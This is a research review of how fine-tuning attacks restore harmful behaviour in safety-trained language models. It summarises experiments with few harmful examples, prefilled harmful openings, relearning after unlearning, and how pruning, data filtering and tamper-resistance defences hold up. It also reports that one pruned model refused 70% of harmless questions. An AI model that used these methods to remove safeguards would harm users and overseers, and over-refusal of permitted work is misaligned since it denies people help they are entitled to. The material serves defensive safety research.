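*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and much-cited case of retained structure in a language model. The researchers used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from before the chatbot era, less likely to produce toxic text. The average toxicity of its continuations of 1,199 provocative prompts, as scored by an automatic classifier, fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

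Before this training, the researchers had found 128 vectors in the model's weights that made insults and swear words more likely whenever the model activated them. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, but many tiny changes elsewhere shifted the model's internal state so that it activated them less. When the researchers made seven of the vectors easier to activate, toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started.

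This evidence avoids the problem of the missing comparison, because the researchers restored the behaviour without further training and so could not have taught it again. But it covers only one small model and a kind of output that often depends on a single word. Dangerous instructions require knowledge spread over many tokens, and a few vectors are unlikely to control them.

### Testing for facts that retraining can't teach

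Research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model, offers a test that doesn't rely on counting training steps. Deeb and Roger take a set of facts that an unlearning method should have removed, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. The facts are independent of each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so knowing some doesn't help with the others. If the model gets the held-out facts right, they must already have been in its weights.

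One study applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. For knowledge from pretraining, accuracy on the test questions returned to at least 88% of the level that the original model reached after the same retraining. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing accounts for some of this accuracy. If the original model scored 80%, a model guessing at random would score 25% and count as 31% recovered. A recovery of 88% would then mean that the model had regained about 83% of the original's accuracy above chance.

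Deeb and Roger also checked the test on one model that lacked the facts and one that still contained them, using invented people with random birth years. The first model had never seen any of the birthdays. After retraining on some of them, it reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the others, not far above chance, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about those. The second model still contained the facts because the researchers had stored them in the first half of its layers and then trained only the second half to hide them. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden facts from 35% to 83%.

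The birthdays were also the clearest exception to the main result, with a recovery rate below 35%, close to guessing, after two of the three unlearning methods. The model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such knowledge is more superficial and easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Studies that teach a model a secret and then remove it may therefore make removal look easier than it is. The test can also miss knowledge that remains, for example if an unlearning method hides each fact in a separate part of the network.

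A later experiment found much less recovery after a different kind of edit. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased concepts such as Harry Potter from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then retrained it on a few paragraphs about each concept. Multiple-choice accuracy returned to 70–76% after earlier erasure methods, but only to 35% after one that also edited the vectors representing individual words. Chance is 25%, and the model may have learned some of the extra ten points from the retraining paragraphs. Checking this would require training a model that had never learned the concepts on the same paragraphs.

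The form of the retraining data can matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then retrained it either on other questions about the forgotten authors or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. Finally, they tested it by asking for the forgotten authors' full names.

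After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors never restored their names, even though the questions included those names. Fine-tuning on questions about other people's names restored the forgotten ones within a few updates. The forgotten names can't be inferred from the names of other authors, so the model must have kept them. A researcher who had tried only the questions about the forgotten authors would have concluded that the names were gone.

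### A secret that returned in one step

A very fast return can still be hard to interpret. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a network with about 810,000 parameters to memorise a sentence containing a short secret. They edited different parts of the network to suppress the secret, then trained it on the secret again. They counted the secret as recovered when its probability, given the opening words, exceeded 0.9.

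| Part edited | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix (part of the attention mechanism) | 1 |
| Feedforward block | 3 |
| Value matrix and feedforward block | 3 |
| Embedding | 2 |

Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. They may be right, but the unedited network already stored the secret, so it can't serve as a baseline for learning it anew. A tiny network that had never been trained on the secret might also memorise it in two or three steps, and the direct test didn't include one. Oddly, the unedited network needed two steps rather than none, which suggests that the first update disturbed what it had stored. In any case, a difference of one step is too small to interpret.

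A second test compared the edited network with one that had random weights, using only background text that did not contain the secret. Neither network recovered the secret within 50 steps, so relearning speed gives no sign of retention in the one test that has the right comparison.

A version with nine secrets gives better evidence. The researchers trained the network to imitate a teacher network that had never memorised the secrets, until it recited them about as rarely as the teacher did. They then used a simple classifier on each network's internal states to tell the openings of memorised texts from other openings. Its accuracy reached 92% on the retrained network and 66% on the teacher. The retrained network had kept some trace of which texts it once knew, but this doesn't show that anyone could read the secrets themselves from that trace.

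### Knowledge and willingness

A harmful reply requires knowledge of the subject and a readiness to answer. A fast return is evidence that the knowledge survived safety training, but not that the readiness did. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, ten harmful examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo to give seriously harmful answers to most requests, on subjects from malware to fraud. Ten examples can't contain the substance of so many answers, so most of it must have been in the weights already, as in Deeb and Roger's test. This is unsurprising, since refusal training doesn't try to remove knowledge, and even methods designed to do so often fail.

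Chat models learn to answer almost every ordinary question, so a few fine-tuning examples may extend that readiness to requests they used to refuse. The model would then become harmful quickly even if nothing remained of the base model's tendency to produce harmful text. Safety training would still count as shallow suppression in the sense that it left the knowledge intact, but the speed of the return would not be evidence of elasticity.

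A useful control would be to teach the same aligned model an unfamiliar, harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a proverb, from the same number of examples. If the new habit spreads to other questions just as quickly, the fast return of harmful replies needs no special explanation. If harmful replies return much faster, something specific to them probably survived safety training, though it would still be necessary to rule out that they return faster because they fit the model's existing habit of answering questions.

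### Identical outputs and different updates

The speed of return also depends on how a network stores a function, and two networks with identical outputs can differ in this. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 1 and 1, or of 10 and 0.1, the output always equals the input, and no test of the outputs could tell the two versions apart. Now train each for one step to give a larger output for an input of 1, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of −1 with respect to the output:

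weights 1 and 1: 1.001 × 1.001 ≈ 1.002

weights 10 and 0.1: 10.0001 × 0.11 ≈ 1.100

The second version's output rises about 50 times as much, even though both versions have retained the same amount. The difference comes entirely from how they divide the same function between their weights.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove a much more general result. They call a model aligned if it avoids every item on a list of forbidden question-and-answer pairs, and robust to a dataset if it still avoids them all after one gradient step on that data, whatever the step size. They prove that, for any such list and any dataset, including a harmless one, an aligned model need not be robust, and no test based only on outputs can certify that it is, even with unlimited queries. The proof requires only mild technical conditions. A second theorem puts no upper limit on how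 many forbidden answers can appear after the step, and the number can grow in proportion to the network's hidden parameters.

The theorems show that such models can exist, but they don't show that ordinary safety training produces them. Bakman and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in language models, but in ones they had deliberately made fragile. Allowing any step size also makes the standard strict, because a large enough step can ruin almost any network.

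Two models can behave the same and still differ in how easily further training changes them, so relearning speed is an imperfect measure of what a model has retained. Rehearsal priming, in which models with the same safety rate relearned at different speeds depending on their earlier training, is a milder case that nobody designed. When an aligned model picks up a harmful output faster than a model that never learned it, the difference could likewise come partly from how the weights are arranged. Evidence that retraining couldn't have produced, such as correct answers to questions outside the retraining data, is less affected by this problem than the number of retraining steps.

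## Experiments that try to make the suppression harder to reverse

The shallow-suppression explanation is that harmful replies return quickly because safety training changes the model so little. If so, they should return more slowly after a deeper change. Researchers have tried training the model to refuse even partway into a reply, deleting weights and filtering the pretraining data, and each method slowed the return in some tests. But a slower return can also mean that the model has become harder to train while the knowledge behind its harmful replies is still intact.

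### The first few tokens

Refusals tend to start with stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training acts mainly on such openings. They ran the same harmful answers through aligned and pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at each token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

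A pretrained model can already complete a refusal if it is given the first few words. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore produce most of its visible effect by changing how replies begin. This leaves the model vulnerable when a harmful opening is supplied. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

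Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. The aligned model had given the harmful openings very little probability, so they produced the largest errors and gradients.

Fine-tuning on harmless data had a similar effect. On a set of dialogue summaries, the share of harmful responses reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that the aligned model is likely to start ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the summaries start at once. Changing those probabilities takes large updates at the same positions where refusals begin. This might also be why the very short answers in Dolly did so much damage in Bach and colleagues' experiments.

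Safety training also changes the probabilities of tokens after the opening of a reply. If it lowered the log-probability of each later token by only 0.3 nats, a 200-token harmful answer would lose 60 nats without a large change at any one position. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppressed each token of 200 rejected replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that trains in stages. The staged models were also more robust to harmful openings supplied by testers.

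### Deeper refusals and protected openings

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the suppression in Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 "safety recovery" examples. In half of the training samples, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The other half were ordinary refusals. The researchers also trained the model on harmless instructions paired with its own answers to keep its general behaviour stable. Afterwards the model diverged much more from the pretrained model at later tokens, and it produced harmful content only 2.8% of the time when given five harmful tokens to continue.

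Their other method changes the later fine-tuning instead of the safety training. It multiplies each token's gradient by

weight = 2σ( −β · gain )

where the gain is the rise in that token's log-probability since fine-tuning began. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the gain grows, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After a gain of 2 nats, the weights are 0.54, 0.04 and 0.90 respectively, so the early tokens soon stop moving while the later ones train almost normally.

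The researchers combined this limit with a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows the effects of the two separately, giving the share of replies after fine-tuning that GPT-4 judged harmful. The last column is for the model with recovery training, which they then fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

| New data | Ordinary | Warm-up only | Limit only | Both | Recovery-trained |
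|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 55.2% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The model without recovery training started at 1.5%. The recovery-trained model presumably started at about 1% or less, since it scored only 0.9% after the mathematics data. Recovery training therefore prevented nearly all of the rise from fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still raised the model's score above 50%. This is roughly what the shallow-suppression explanation predicts, although the comparison model had no extra safety training. Training it on the same 256 refusals without the harmful openings would show whether the benefit came from the depth of the refusals or just from the additional training.

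When the model was fine-tuned on dialogue summaries, the early-token limit did nothing by itself, while a learning-rate warm-up removed almost the whole rise in harmful responses. Most of that rise came from a few oversized first updates, which needn't involve any pull toward the pretraining distribution, so a fast return of harmful responses is not enough to show such a pull. When the model was fine-tuned on harmful examples, the warm-up made no difference, and the early-token limit cut the share of harmful responses by two thirds even without it.

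The limit's success with harmful data suggests that harmful behaviour returns largely through changes to the opening of the reply. When Qi and colleagues applied the weak limit (β of 0.1) at every position, 86.2% of replies were harmful. Applying the strong limit everywhere kept this to 0.5%, but accuracy on the mathematics task fell to 2.1%. However, protecting the opening may still let the rest of a harmful answer become more probable, and the rate of harmful replies wouldn't reveal this. The method also works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could require it, but nobody could force people who have downloaded the weights to use it.

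A model may also recognise harm deep in a reply without having learned to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn partway through replies and examined the model's internal state at those points. These states made harmful and harmless replies easier to tell apart as the replies got longer. Some of the safety behaviour deep in a reply may therefore require only connecting the model's existing recognition of harm to refusal.

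### Deleting the weights that support harmful replies

A more drastic way to deepen the change is to remove part of the network. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, scored every weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make those answers less probable. They set the weights with the strongest negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Deleting random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

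The researchers then fine-tuned the pruned and unpruned models on Dolly. They scored replies to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, a classifier whose scores run from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully useful harmful answer. The "before" scores come from a separate test of the same models with plain English requests. The last column shows the change in log-odds, treating the average score as a probability.

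| Model | Before | After Dolly | Rise | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unpruned | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.274 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unpruned | 0.088 | 0.204 | 0.116 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pruned | 0.011 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, unpruned | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.129 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, pruned | 0.013 | 0.153 | 0.140 | 2.6 |

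Orgad and colleagues report a significantly smaller increase in the pruned models. This is clearly true of Llama, where pruning prevented almost 90% of the increase. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it prevented a little over a third. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increase was about the same with or without pruning, and the pruned version finished lower only because it started lower.

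Both pruned Qwen models' scores changed more than twice as much in log-odds as those of their unpruned versions. The log-odds column is only a rough guide because an average score isn't a probability, but the pruned models' scores near zero could hide a large change. On this evidence, pruning slowed the return of harmful responses in one of the three models, or perhaps two.

Some of the pruned models' safety comes from overcaution. The pruned Llama refused 70.1% of a set of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. Overcaution doesn't explain all of the safety, though. When the researchers disabled refusals and supplied a harmful opening, the pruned Llama scored 0.35 and the unpruned one about 0.67.

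Fine-tuning the pruned models on only 30 harmful examples brought back much of the harmful output, so the knowledge had survived the pruning. The recovery was incomplete, and some replies copied the form of a harmful answer without giving anything usable. The pruned models could still explain why a request was dangerous.

Another result suggests that safety training changes more than the opening of a reply. Orgad and colleagues pruned successive training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, allowing each to lose up to ten points of accuracy on trivia questions. They again tested with refusals disabled and a harmful opening supplied. Pruning could cut harmfulness by only 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, but by 94.1% after preference training with DPO. The preference training, or something that happened alongside it, apparently made the weights behind harmful replies easier to separate from the rest.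 The researchers acknowledge that only a controlled training run could identify the cause.

### Keeping the knowledge out of pretraining

If harmful replies return quickly because the model learned their content in pretraining, a model that never learned it should need much more fine-tuning to produce them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models by removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* instead changed the text about AI in that data.

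Their filter first searched every document for listed terms, and its strictest form discarded any document containing at least two. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining set. For the final stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on topics that stand in for dangerous information. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

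The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that they were more than ten times as resistant as models with the post-training safeguards used for comparison. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains an unfiltered model to scramble its internal states when it processes harmful material.

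The filtered models provide a comparison that most relearning studies lack. Models protected by the post-training safeguards relearned more than ten times faster than the filtered models learned, so the safeguards must have left something useful in place. The arrangement of the weights could explain part of this gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The later training used 300 million tokens, which is still a small amount of text for pretraining. If the removed documents were of average length, the strict filter took about 42 billion tokens out of the main pretraining set, although much of that text was probably harmless. The later training therefore used less than 1% as much text as the filter had removed. The filtered models might well acquire the knowledge with more data, but they would be learning it for the first time.

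The study tested the models' knowledge rather than their willingness to answer harmful requests. The models had no instruction tuning or refusal training, so the study didn't measure how fast a safety-trained chat model would start complying again. The results are also hard to apply to harms that need no special knowledge, such as insults or threats. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

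### Resistance that disappears in a different test

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, as the first method to stay robust under the paper's stress tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal states for harmful answers toward random noise. Repeating the attacks with different random seeds overturned conclusions from the original evaluations, as did changing the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the fine-tuning data.

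Small details matter so much partly because harmful replies return so quickly. In the run on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful replies rose by 54 percentage points between the second and fourth steps. A seed that delayed this rise by two steps could make a defence look excellent in a test that stopped at step four, but make no difference by step ten.

The learning rate and the length of training can matter even more. The two-weight network from the earlier example shows why. One version has weights of 1 and 0.0001, and the other has weights of 0.01 and 0.01, so both turn an input of 1 into an output of 0.0001. Both are then trained toward a larger output, as before.

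| Weights | Learning rate | Steps until the output reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.0001 | 0.01 | 73 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 463 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.1 | 49 |

The second version looks resistant because each weight's gradient depends on the size of the other weight, and both weights are small. After 300 steps at the lower learning rate, its output is only 0.04. But it retains everything the first version has, and raising the rate tenfold removes the apparent protection.

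Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences, including Booster. They applied each to four chat models and fine-tuned the defended models on 9,000 harmful examples for up to 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. At 21 points in each run, they measured general ability and scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT. Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start of all 72 defended runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

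Harmfulness usually started to rise within the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended models, so most of these defences delayed it only modestly. The study used one seed per run and one harmful dataset, so it provides little evidence about the variation that Qi, Wei and colleagues found. This limitation matters less for a result that was consistent in direction across 72 runs than it would for a single defence that appeared to work.

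### Telling lost capability from slower training

VAA, which trains refusals to survive small changes in the weights, appeared to work on Zephyr-7B, whose harmfulness score never rose above 0.069. But the model's general ability score was only 0.425 before the attack began, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, and it ended at 0.378 at the highest learning rate. This could explain the low harmfulness score, because a model that answers everything badly will also answer harmful requests badly. With the same defence and learning rate, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness peaked at 0.363, then fell to 0.241 as its general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. This late fall in harmfulness looks more like general damage than recovered safety.

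In other runs, harmful behaviour returned without a loss of general ability. When Llama-2-7B-Chat with a defence called Vaccine was fine-tuned at the highest learning rate, its harmfulness score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while its general ability improved. The model had evidently kept what it needed to produce harmful answers.

Tests without any fine-tuning can also expose a capability that seems lost. The pruned Llama had resisted fine-tuning on Dolly better than either Qwen model. But when Orgad and colleagues put 16 examples of harmful compliance in the prompt, it scored 0.245, slightly above the unpruned model's 0.218. With four examples it had scored only 0.004. Both pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 with up to 256 examples, even though ordinary fine-tuning had raised their scores more. Evidently, a model that resists fine-tuning better than another can still resist prompting worse.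 *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal states with fewer resources than they need to retrain it.

Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test would show more directly whether a defended model has lost the facts or is merely hard to train. If it is merely hard to train, it should recover the facts left out of fine-tuning once the fine-tuning succeeds, whereas a model that has lost them would do no better than chance.
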